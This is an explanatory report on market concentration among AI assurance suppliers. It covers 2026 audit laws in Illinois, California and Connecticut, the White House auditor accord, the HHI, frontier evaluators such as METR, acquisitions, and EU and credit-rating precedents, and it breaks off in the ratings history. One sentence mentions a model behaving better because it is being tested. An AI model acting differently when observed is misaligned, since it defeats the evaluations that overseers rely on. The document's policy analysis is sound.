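# Concentration and capture risks when few firms supply AI assurance

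## What AI assurance is, who pays for it and who relies on it

AI assurance is the work of checking an AI system, or the company that makes it, and reporting the result so that others can rely on it. Its suppliers, or assurers, include companies, non-profit groups, universities and government institutes. Their work ranges from testing what a model can do to examining a developer's safety procedures each year. Until recently, the makers of the most capable models mostly decided for themselves whether to let an outsider check anything. In 2026, Illinois required the largest of them to have a yearly audit, California passed rules on who may act as an AI auditor, and six companies told the White House that each would hire an auditor by the end of the year.

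Suppose a developer in 2028 has a very large model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which passed as SB 315, it must hire an outside firm each year to audit its compliance. The developer chooses and pays the firm. It must allow the firm access to the internal material the firm reasonably needs, but may require it to read that material on the premises and restrict copying and note-taking. The firm then writes a report, which its lead auditor signs. Within 30 days, the developer posts a summary and a redacted copy on its website and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. If the report points to a breach, the Attorney General can sue. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the penalty at up to $1 million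 for an initial violation and $3 million for each later one. A bank choosing between AI vendors can also read the redacted copy and decide not to buy from the developer.

Four roles recur in arrangements of this kind. The developer makes the system and needs the report. The assurer does the checking. A relying party acts on the report without having commissioned it. Here the relying parties are the Attorney General and the bank, but elsewhere they might include an insurer or a member of the public. Finally, an accreditor or regulator may decide who is fit to check. Illinois barely provides for this last role. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and experience of working with people who know the safety of frontier models (the largest and most capable ones). But the audit clause names no body to test this beforehand, so the developer is the first to judge whether its own auditor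 qualifies.

Under the client-pays model, known as issuer-pays in credit rating, the AI developer chooses and pays the assurer that assesses it. The people who most need a candid answer usually pay nothing and have no contract with the assurer. Illinois keeps this model but prohibits the developer and assurer from holding a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Both limits are worth having, but the developer can still hire a different assurer the next year.

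The relying party also sees less than the assurer did, because the developer makes redactions on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, and must justify them only as far as those concerns permit. The audit also covers less than a buyer at a bank might suppose. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with one section of the Act, which mainly requires the developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must address ten listed matters, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, but the developer sets those thresholds and could pass the audit with lax ones if it followed its framework carefully.

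### Kinds of assurance

Evaluation, audit and certification are used to answer different questions, but writers on AI policy often treat the terms as interchangeable. A reader who mistakes one for another will misjudge what a report proves.

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to run such tests before the companies release their models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the developers may hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure the underlying capability. Evaluation methods are immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals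 for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and says there is little agreement among experts about which risks matter most or how they might arise.

An audit, such as the yearly Illinois examination, checks a company's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, usually using evidence the public cannot see. The examination can find no fault with a developer that followed its procedures even if its model has alarming capabilities, while an evaluation can find nothing alarming in a model whose developer ignored all its published procedures.

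The word "audit" also has an older and looser use. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis that legislators received before a hearing, counts a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica as an AI audit. ProPublica studied COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, and found that it rated Black people as more likely to reoffend than white people, even after controlling for prior crimes, age and gender. ProPublica had no client to please, but it also had no access to the program's inner workings. Uninvited investigators tend to be more independent than assurers hired by the developer, but to know less about the system.

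Certification is a formal statement by an assurer that a product or management system meets a standard. One example is AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from the company AIUC. AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, have begun to offer it together with a SOC 2 examination, a well-established review of how a firm protects its customers' data. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the package includes new technical tests every quarter. Avani Desai heads Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance. A certificate reduces a long examination to a single result, which is convenient for a buyer with many vendors to vet but doesn't show what the examiner left out of scope.

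Accreditation is a body's declaration that an assurer is competent and impartial. California is setting up a version of this for AI, called designation. Its Government Operations Agency will designate auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs) after judging their expertise, staff and handling of conflicts of interest. Developers do not receive this designation, and a customer can't infer anything about a particular model from an IVO's status.

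A register is a list of assurers, and being listed proves less than accreditation does. California's AI Auditor Registry, due by 1 January 2029, will publish information that auditors supply about themselves and let members of the public report misconduct. Developers use compliance software to prepare for audits. In a sales pitch, the vendor Airia (2026) cited the passage of SB 315 to tell companies that they need tools that generate "audit-ready documentation" automatically. When such a tool assembles the evidence, the auditor starts from whatever the tool was built to collect. Registers, test suites, audit methods, certificates and compliance software together make up the assurance infrastructure, the shared means by which assurers produce and record their findings.

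### Where the demand comes from

The Illinois Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Levi and colleagues note that it passed despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state rules of this kind. The Act covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first crosses the revenue threshold, whichever is later.

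California's SB 813 sets rules for auditors but does not require any developer to undergo an audit. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it and a second bill on 9 September 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) calls the two bills "new audit requirements", but the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) says that nobody has to engage an IVO, or submit to an audit under the statute, as a condition of developing or running an AI system in the state. The Government Operations Agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how an auditor applies to become an IVO, what criteria it must meet and how it can lose the title. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", provided that, as in Illinois, the fee does not depend on the findings. It must also have no operational or management dependence on that company.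 Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence.

The second statute, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), governs the wider trade and bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit after 1 January 2029 without first registering. SB 813 defines such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A registered auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if another interest would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these rules because the state's Board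 of Accountancy already supervises them.

Illinois requires developers to buy assurance but does not license the sellers, while California regulates sellers but leaves buying voluntary. Virginia has done neither yet. Its HB 797, which is now law, only directs a legislative commission to study licensing IVOs and recommend a bill, which could reach legislators in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme in which a state department may approve up to five IVOs.

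The European Union's AI Act is also law, although its main assurance duties do not yet apply. Before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market, such as one that screens job applicants, it must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the uses the Act lists, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Notified bodies, which are certifiers designated by a member state, assess some biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices for which older EU rules already require them. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

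The most immediate demand for AI assurance comes from a White House accord with no legal force, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work, and have a board committee review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to the Associated Press reporters Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Its text leaves open the possibility that these steps may later become law. On 3 December the companies accepted a deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring the auditor and a target of 31 January 2027 for the board committee's first meeting, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force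 sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for completing any work. Desai adds that the accord does not define who may conduct the assessments or what independence means. Her firm would gain from stricter qualifications, but she is right that two signatories could keep the same promise with reviews of very different rigour.

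Six of the most important clients in the market will choose their auditors about a year before California has criteria for an IVO and two years before its registry opens. SB 813 requires the Californian agency that writes those criteria to consider standards and best practices published by AI auditors, so the firms that win the early contracts will probably help shape the criteria.

At the federal level there are only bills. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026 with bipartisan support, would require the largest frontier developers to retain licensed IVOs, which would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal overseers, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. It grew out of a June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which already had a subtitle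 on independent verification. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that a revised version would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would both require developers to buy audits and license the auditors, requirements that Illinois and California have separately.

Some demand for assurance would exist without legislation. A company that builds a product on someone else's model wants to know which safeguards an outsider has examined, and large customers can require that information by contract. Insurers have a similar interest. Developers have also asked for compulsory checks. Anthropic argued in 2024 that third-party testing would probably become a legal requirement but that nobody yet knew what the standards should be. By June 2026, according to the California committee's analysis,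 Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei was calling for mandatory tests by a qualified third party for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated AI research. A developer that already pays for outside review has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay as well, whatever its other motives.

### Why governments turn to private assurers

A government could do all this checking with its own staff, as it does when it inspects meat or licenses pilots. The best-known argument for using private firms comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that officials understand AI systems less well than the people who build them, that detailed rules go out of date quickly, and that self-regulation by the companies gives the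 public no say. They propose a market of private firms as a middle course between government regulation and self-regulation.

The market has three actors: governments, private regulators, and "targets", the businesses that governments want to regulate. The government sets the outcomes it wants, licenses several private regulators in each field, for-profit or non-profit, and requires every target to buy regulatory services from one of them. The private regulators decide how to achieve the outcomes and compete for targets on the cost and efficiency of their methods. Their authority comes partly from their contracts with targets and partly from the government, which may permit them to impose requirements and collect fines. The government checks whether the private regulators achieve the outcomes it set. Competition is supposed to encourage new methods and keep costs down, and licensing is supposed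 to stop regulators from competing by being lenient.

Hadfield has since restated the case in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, written with Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, the non-profit organisation that sponsored SB 813. They distinguish two shortages that debates about regulation often confuse. Governments lack the technical knowledge that private firms have, and firms lack democratic authority, which only governments have. Deciding how much danger to accept in exchange for innovation requires that authority because it is a choice about values. Four tasks therefore stay with the state: giving the rules legitimacy, setting baselines that bind everyone, saying who is liable for harm, and granting and withdrawing the licences. They bluntly criticise self-regulation on its own, which they think can weaken political support for binding law by creating an appearance of accountability.

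The argument is most persuasive about the problem, since few people dispute that the necessary knowledge sits mainly inside the developers or that legislatures move slowly. The remedy depends on an assumption that is harder to accept, that a government too uninformed to write technical rules can still judge the firms that write them. Hadfield and Freedman answer that officials need only specify outcomes, such as emissions levels and accident rates. An inspector can measure emissions, and road accidents happen often enough to count. But an AI-assisted biological attack, the kind of outcome that worries frontier regulators, may never occur or may occur once. After years without one, the government would still know little about whether a private regulator had done its work well or been lucky. For risks like these, the government would have to judge the regulator's methods, which requires the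 technical knowledge that the market was meant to let it do without.

Hadfield and Freedman cite as precedents FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and ICANN, which manages internet names and began under delegation from the US government. Both show that a state can hand technical work to a private organisation and keep some control over it. But neither has rivals, so they offer no evidence that several private regulators would compete for the same clients and stay strict. If anything, they suggest that private oversight tends to end up with one organisation per field.

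The laws of 2026 adopt only parts of the theory. Illinois makes the purchase compulsory, but its auditors check compliance with a statute and cannot set requirements themselves. California has something like the licence, but the service remains optional. Both states have made it easier to use one audit to meet more than one set of requirements. Under SB 813, the Californian agency must accept, where practicable, reports that an auditor prepared for substantially similar requirements elsewhere. Illinois will treat a developer as compliant if it meets a designated federal standard that includes an equivalent audit. These provisions spare developers from paying for the same work more than once, and they mean more people will rely on each report.

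The opening case had one developer, one audit firm, one Attorney General and one bank. If the audit firm made a mistake, the damage would be limited to a few parties, and another firm working for another developer might catch a similar mistake there. Suppose instead that the same firm audits four of the six companies that signed the White House accord, that two states and a federal agency accept its reports, that thousands of customers rely on its certificates when they buy, and that its methods have become the official criteria for every other assurer. Each contract might look the same as before, with the same fee rules and the same signature. The question is what changes when the same few assurers serve everyone.

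## How concentrated the supply of AI assurance is, and why

Concentration is the degree to which a few suppliers hold most of a market, so any claim about it depends on how the market is defined. Very few outsiders examine the internal systems of frontier developers, so a firm that audited four of the six companies behind the White House accord would dominate that market. The same firm would have only a small share of a wider market that included the hundreds of firms offering to check AI systems for banks, hospitals and employers.

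AI assurance covers more than one market, because competition authorities define a market by asking which suppliers a buyer could realistically switch to. An employer that wants a recruitment tool checked for bias can choose among small specialists, consultancies and accountants. A developer that needs to know whether its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon can't use most of those firms.

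### Measuring concentration

The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To calculate it, take each supplier's percentage share of the market, square it, and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The concentration score is the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopolist scores 100², or 10,000, and five equal suppliers score 5 × 20² = 2,000. If two of the five merge, the new firm has 40% of the market and the score becomes 40² + 3 × 20² = 2,800. The score rises, even though the same people may be doing the same work, because squaring gives large suppliers more weight than their market share alone would.

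The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department use the 2023 US merger guidelines to decide which mergers to challenge. The guidelines define a market as highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800, and they presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the market above that level and raises the index by more than 100. The merger in the example raises it by 800. The previous threshold for a highly concentrated market was 2,500, according to an analysis on JD Supra. The Commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, announced in February 2025 that the 2023 guidelines were still in effect. Reason's *Meet the New FTC—Same as the Old FTC* criticised that decision, calling an approach based on market shares anachronistic. The criticism partly applies to assurance too, because the index measures only how suppliers divide the business, and a market with a low score can still have many careless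 auditors.

For a given number of suppliers, the score is lowest when all have equal shares, and it then equals 10,000 divided by the number of suppliers. Six equal suppliers score 1,667 and five score 2,000, so a market with five or fewer suppliers is always highly concentrated under the current guidelines. A market with more suppliers can still have a high score. If one of twelve suppliers has 40% of the market and the other eleven divide the rest equally, the score is about 1,927.

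Connecticut law builds high concentration into the state's pilot scheme by limiting it to five IVOs. The Department of Consumer Protection will run the pilot under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which the governor signed on 2 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026). The General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), from earlier that spring, set the same limit, and legislators kept it when they rewrote the scheme. The new version takes effect on 1 October 2027, according to the General Assembly's official bill analysis (2026), and the pilot ends on 31 March 2031.

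The index for approved IVOs therefore cannot fall below 2,000 while the limit lasts, or below 3,333 if only three organisations win approval. Other assurers may still sell assurance in Connecticut, but the Act's rule on using a verification as evidence in private lawsuits over injury or property damage covers only approved IVOs.

The choice may be even narrower for any particular developer. Each applicant describes the harms it intends to cover and proposes its own definition, metrics and targets for acceptable risk. The Act does not require two IVOs to cover the same harm. If one specialises in medical advice and another in data privacy, a developer worried about medical advice has one approved supplier, and the index for that service is 10,000.

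A limit is reasonable in a trial, because a department with a small budget can watch five organisations more closely than fifty. By the end of 2028, the department must recommend legislation on reciprocity with other states, where appropriate. If other states accept Connecticut's approvals, the limit could also influence which assurers succeed there.

### Evaluators of frontier models

There is no official list of the organisations able to test the most capable models, so the best available count is the membership of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, counts twelve member organisations. One of them, the non-profit Transluce, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. For its launch event, the Forum listed speakers from Transluce, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the think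 tank RAND, the non-profit evaluator METR and AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of frontier developers.

Twelve is a rough count that could be too high or too low. It includes Forum members such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, which is mainly a policy organisation and can't replace a laboratory that tests models for biological risk. It leaves out commercial testers and large consultancies that work outside the Forum. Adding the ten members of the international network of public evaluators, which includes the UK's AI Security Institute, would nearly double the count, but a developer can't hire a government institute as the "independent external auditor" that the accord requires.

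METR's client list reveals more about concentration than the number of evaluators does. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. Four of those five, including Anthropic and counting Google DeepMind as Google, signed the White House accord. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like that of an employee. The hypothetical at the start of this section is therefore close to what already exists, although METR's pilots and risk reviews are not the same as a yearly statutory audit.

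The market for deep evaluation of frontier models is already concentrated, though calculating its Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) would take figures for fees or staff time as well as a list of clients. One small non-profit has assessed most of the leading American developers, and only a handful of others have comparable experience. Anthropic is adding to that handful by also using SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

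The count may also overstate the number of separate groups. Bak-Coleman notes that the same names recur across the Forum's members. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on the board of the evaluator METR, used to be its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Dattani also co-founded AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, according to the signature on the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how developers should work with outside evaluators.

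If the twelve members had equal shares, their concentration score would be 833 counted separately, or 2,500 if they behaved as four groups of three. The second figure is only an illustration, since a shared adviser is a much weaker tie than a shared owner. Bak-Coleman is a hostile critic who dismisses warnings of human extinction as "crank claims", but the overlaps in personnel are easy to check, and they are hard to avoid in a field this small. Shared funders are another tie, though they matter more for conflicts of interest than for counting suppliers.

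### Certifiers, notified bodies and software

The market is much more open further from the frontier. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Large international certifiers such as BSI, DNV and SGS sell certification against it, as does Schellman. Entry is fairly easy because a certifier that already audits information security can extend its accreditation to the new standard without building a laboratory. ISO's yearly survey counts certificates by country and standard, which doesn't show how certifiers divide the work, and the claim that a few of them will dominate is a forecast.

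Notified bodies under the EU's AI Act are even harder to count in a useful way, because the EU has postponed the duties that would create most of their business. A notified body that assesses medical devices can also check compliance with the AI requirements if it meets the Act's competence conditions. The supply for medical AI will therefore come largely from existing certifiers, which have recently been in severely short supply.

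Compliance software has the cost structure that most favours large suppliers. Companies such as Vanta, Drata and OneTrust sell tools that collect evidence for several kinds of audit, including ISO/IEC 42001. Once a vendor has written the connections to its customers' systems, adding another customer costs little. Auditors also get used to a tool's evidence format, which gives the next customer a reason to pick the same tool. Both effects make a market of a few large vendors more likely, but this too is a forecast, because there are many sellers now and no reliable figures for their shares of AI work.

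British evidence suggests that the wider market is crowded. In November 2024 the UK government estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the country, 84 of them specialists. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, interviewed suppliers and found a growing number offering a wide variety of services. But the DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024) also reports that larger suppliers were more likely to offer a full technical audit, while smaller ones often provided a more hands-off review of a client's governance. Only a few of the larger suppliers had global reach, so a multinational that wants a full technical audit in several countries has far fewer than 524 firms to choose from.

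A year later, *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, still found the field "fragmented" and its efforts "largely ad hoc". The 15 professionals and experts interviewed broadly agreed on what assurance is for but disagreed about how to put the necessary skills into practice. This is good evidence against any claim that a few firms already control AI assurance as a whole. It is weaker evidence about where the field is heading, because young industries often have many small suppliers with incompatible methods. The professional standards that *Going pro?* recommends could help small suppliers prove their worth or make it too expensive for them to stay in business.

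### Acquisitions

As the number of suppliers grew, larger companies bought some of the better-known ones. The companies involved announced the deals below in 2025 and 2026. Most of the acquired firms sold testing or monitoring tools, which clients use to prepare for an audit or to watch a system between audits.

| Buyer | Acquired company | Announced | What it supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | April 2025 | Security scanning and testing of AI models |
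| Meta | Scale AI (49% stake) | June 2025 | Training data and model evaluations |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | August 2025 | Monitoring of how staff and software use AI |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | September 2025 | Simulated attacks and live safeguards |
| Check Point | Lakera | September 2025 | Simulated attacks and live safeguards |
| Zscaler | SPLX | November 2025 | Automated simulated attacks |
| OpenAI | Promptfoo | March 2026 | Open-source tests for AI applications |

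Five of the seven buyers are security or networking companies. Their purchases may increase competition, since a start-up with a large parent can reach more customers. The other two buyers develop frontier models. In early 2025, Scale AI announced that it was the first independent evaluator for the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), and within months Meta owned almost half of Scale AI.

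The HHI does not change when a developer that sells no testing buys a tester, because the tester's market share simply passes to a new owner. But the developer's rivals then have one fewer tester they would trust with their secrets, and there is one fewer that could plausibly be called independent of the developer. A better measure for assurance would count, for each client, only the suppliers in which neither the client nor any of its competitors has a large stake, a number that such an acquisition can reduce.

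### Why the supply narrows

Much of an assurer's spending comes before its first client. It has to build tests, keep them current, secure its systems and hire people who can interpret the results. Suppose this costs $10 million a year and each audit costs another $1 million. A newcomer with one client would have to charge $11 million to break even, while an established assurer with five clients could charge $3 million each. Because there are only a few frontier developers to serve, few assurers can get enough clients to charge the lower price.

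Governments face similar constraints. Scale AI argued that building in-house testing would be costly and slow for a government, an argument that also helped sell its own services. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that participants at a meeting of the international network noted that evaluators have limited money, people and time and have to choose what to measure.

The shortage of qualified people makes the problem worse because money doesn't solve it quickly. Interviewees in *Going pro?* thought assurance professionals need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk. Many of the DRCF's suppliers had trouble finding staff with the full range of skills. Fortune (2026) likewise identified finding enough qualified auditors as one of the problems with AVERI's plan for auditing frontier developers. When experts are scarce, an assurer that already employs several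 can take on the next contract, while a new assurer may have to recruit them from the established one.

Expertise in frontier models also depends on access, which developers control. Outsiders learn how a developer's safeguards fail by working with those safeguards. The industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), describes its members as using third-party assessments "where appropriate", and the members decide when that is. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in assessing frontier models and in the ways such assessments go wrong, for example when a model behaves better because it is being tested. These sensible requirements also favour organisations that developers have already let in, so one engagement helps an evaluator win the next. Beyond frontier models, DRCF interviewees also reported difficulty getting access to clients' systems, especially when another company had built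 them. Some seconded staff to the client or had access written into procurement contracts, both of which are easier for a large supplier to negotiate.

Reputation has a similar effect. Relying parties can't easily judge an audit, so they look at who signed it, and a developer that wants the public to believe the result has reason to hire a well-known firm. Illinois reinforces this by requiring an auditor with "demonstrated competence", which is hard to show without earlier clients. Reputation can also rule out candidates. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. To avoid that criticism, a developer may turn to a big accounting or consulting firm, which is well known but perhaps has less experience testing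 frontier models.

Licensing can favour large firms, which can spread the expense of applying over many clients. In Connecticut, an applicant must define acceptable levels of risk, choose metrics and data sources, and write procedures for monitoring, suspension and corrective action before it earns anything from the scheme. But licensing can also help small firms, because buyers can rely on the state's check instead of a firm's reputation. Which effect is stronger depends mostly on how expensive the application is and whether the number of licences is limited. Connecticut's application is demanding, and the state limits the number of licences.

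Recognition across borders also affects concentration. If every state and country requires its own assurer, small local firms survive, but developers pay repeatedly for similar work. If authorities accept each other's reports, a good small assurer can sell anywhere, but so can the largest firm. The certifier Nemko Digital has joined the Appia Foundation, a new international body that aims to put evidence about AI systems into a form that others can recognise and rely on. Common formats lower the cost of entering a foreign market. They are most likely to help small firms if they arrive before buyers have settled on a few large suppliers, and the accord companies are choosing their suppliers now.

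### Two European precedents

Company audit in the European Union is the clearest example of where these pressures can lead. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four since Arthur Andersen's collapse reduced five large firms to four, dominate the audits of "public-interest entities", which include listed companies, banks and insurers. Demarigny (2024), in *Audit expansion and the 'butterfly effect'*, cites European Commission figures that put the four firms' share of revenue from these audits above 86%. Even if they split 86% equally, they would contribute 4 × 21.5² = 1,849 to the HHI, enough to exceed the American threshold without counting the other firms.

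The Commission also found that when companies invited auditors to bid, only one firm did so in 16% of cases, and two or three did in another 59%. Three quarters of these companies therefore had at most three auditors to choose from. The effective choice may be smaller, because an audit firm must stay independent of its client and can be ruled out by other work it does for the same company. The number of firms auditing public-interest entities has fallen since the EU reformed its audit law in 2014.

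Demarigny predicted that the Big Four accounting firms would also come to dominate the assurance of algorithms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have independent audits. When Demarigny wrote, there were 19 of them, the audits required heavy investment, and companies were likely to ask the auditors they already had. Demarigny worked for Mazars, a rival of the Big Four that would gain from reforms to reduce their dominance, so the prediction deserves some suspicion. But it has held up fairly well, as Big Four firms carried out most of the first audits, which the platforms published in late 2024. X instead hired the consultancy FTI Consulting, and the foundation behind Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a specialist in AI assurance.

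Financial auditing is an imperfect comparison for AI assurance. Financial auditors check accounts under mature standards, and a multinational needs an audit firm with offices in dozens of countries. A frontier developer needs an assurer with deep technical skill in one or two places. That should favour small specialists for evaluations, but yearly compliance audits of the kind Illinois requires look more like the Big Four's usual work. Different firms could therefore end up dominating the two markets.

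In the other precedent, medical devices, stricter regulation reduced the number of certifiers. Under the EU's older directives, more than 50 notified bodies could certify devices. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 raised the requirements for these bodies and made them all reapply for designation. When the regulation began to apply in May 2021, only about 20 had been designated. Some of the others were still waiting for a decision, and some had left the business.

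Supply shrank but demand did not, because manufacturers needed new certificates for devices already on sale. By October 2022, notified bodies had received about 8,100 applications under the new rules and issued about 2,000 certificates. Hospitals risked losing products when the old certificates expired. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline for many existing devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk class. By 2025 the number of designated bodies had recovered to about 50.

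The recovery shows that a shortage caused by tighter rules can be temporary, but it took about four years, and the EU had to relax its own timetable in the meantime. Lawmakers could face the same problem with AI assurance, since demand is rising quickly. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. If several of them start to require audits at about the same time and set strict tests for auditors, the first firms to qualify will have more work than they can do and little need to compete. Governments could avoid this by approving auditors well before the duty to hire them begins. But California's registry opens in 2029, a year after the Illinois audits begin.

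### What scale is good for

The DRCF found that bigger suppliers offered fuller technical audits, which suggests that larger firms can audit in more depth, at least up to a point. A firm with many specialists can examine a model's behaviour, its security and the company's procedures together and notice when a weakness in one undermines the others. But the DRCF also heard that larger suppliers may lack expertise in narrow fields such as facial recognition or automated recruitment.

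Large assurers also make results easier to compare. When one evaluator tests five developers in the same way, a regulator can see which has the weakest safeguards, which may be impossible if five evaluators each use their own method. Connecticut's pilot could have this problem because each IVO may propose its own definition of acceptable risk. Common standards can provide some of this comparability when there are several assurers. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, and the Forum lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. But AEF-1 governs matters such as independence and access, so two evaluators could both follow it while using very different tests.

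Bargaining power is perhaps the most important benefit of serving many clients. An assurer that gets half its income from one developer will find it hard to publish a damaging report about that developer, but if the developer provides only a twentieth of its income, it can afford to lose the contract. Serving many clients protects an assurer's independence, though it also raises concentration. A large assurer can also refuse a job when the developer withholds documents, and others will notice the refusal.

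This protection is weaker at the frontier because there are so few clients there. An assurer that served all six accord companies equally would still depend on each for about 17% of its income from them. A general firm such as Accenture has thousands of other customers and could survive the loss of any developer, but it may also hope to sell that developer other services. In its letter, the Forum asks each developer to embed several evaluation organisations with different expertise and to let them report where they disagree, which is meant to provide the benefits of size without relying on one firm. That would give each developer several sources of criticism, but if all six chose the same three organisations, the supply as a whole would be no less concentrated than before.

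## When rules require a private opinion: the record of credit rating agencies

Concentration does more harm when relying parties can't ignore the few available suppliers. Required reliance occurs when a rule or contract gives a private assurer's opinion legal or commercial effect. If a pension fund's mandate lets it buy only bonds above a certain credit rating, its managers must act on the rating whether or not they believe it. An investor who follows a rating agency because its past ratings proved right relies on it by choice, and could stop after a few inaccurate ratings.

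Requiring companies to buy an opinion is weaker than requiring anyone to act on it. From 2028 Illinois will make large developers buy audits, but a favourable audit won't require a bank to do anything. Connecticut goes slightly further, since parties to some lawsuits will be able to use an approved IVO's verification as evidence. American financial regulators went much further. For more than seventy years, their rules used private agencies' letter grades to determine which bonds a bank could own and, later, how much capital it had to hold against them.

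The case against those rules has four premises. First, a rule gives a rating legal effect, so a borrower needs a good one to reach the buyers bound by the rule. Second, the borrower is then paying for access to those buyers, and demand for the rating no longer depends on its accuracy. Kruck (2017), in *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries*, calls what the agency then sells a "regulatory licence", a term borrowed from the legal scholar Frank Partnoy. Third, the rule must specify whose ratings count, which protects the recognised agencies from newcomers. Fourth, everyone under the rule acts on the same rating, so an error affects them all, including those who would have judged better for themselves.

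Each premise could be false on its own. An agency that sells licences might still rate carefully to protect its reputation, and the agencies say this concern keeps them honest. Newcomers might struggle even if no rule held them back.

### How ratings acquired legal force

John Moody published the first public bond ratings, mostly of railway bonds, in 1909. By 1924 three other firms had followed, and all four sold their ratings to investors in manuals. Investors who distrusted one firm's ratings could buy another's manual or none at all. According to the Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*, this changed in 1936, when the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, prohibited banks from buying "speculative" securities, as determined by "recognized rating manuals". Banks could now hold only investment-grade bonds, meaning those rated BBB or better on the Standard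 & Poor's (S&P) scale. Insurance and pension regulators later wrote similar rules.

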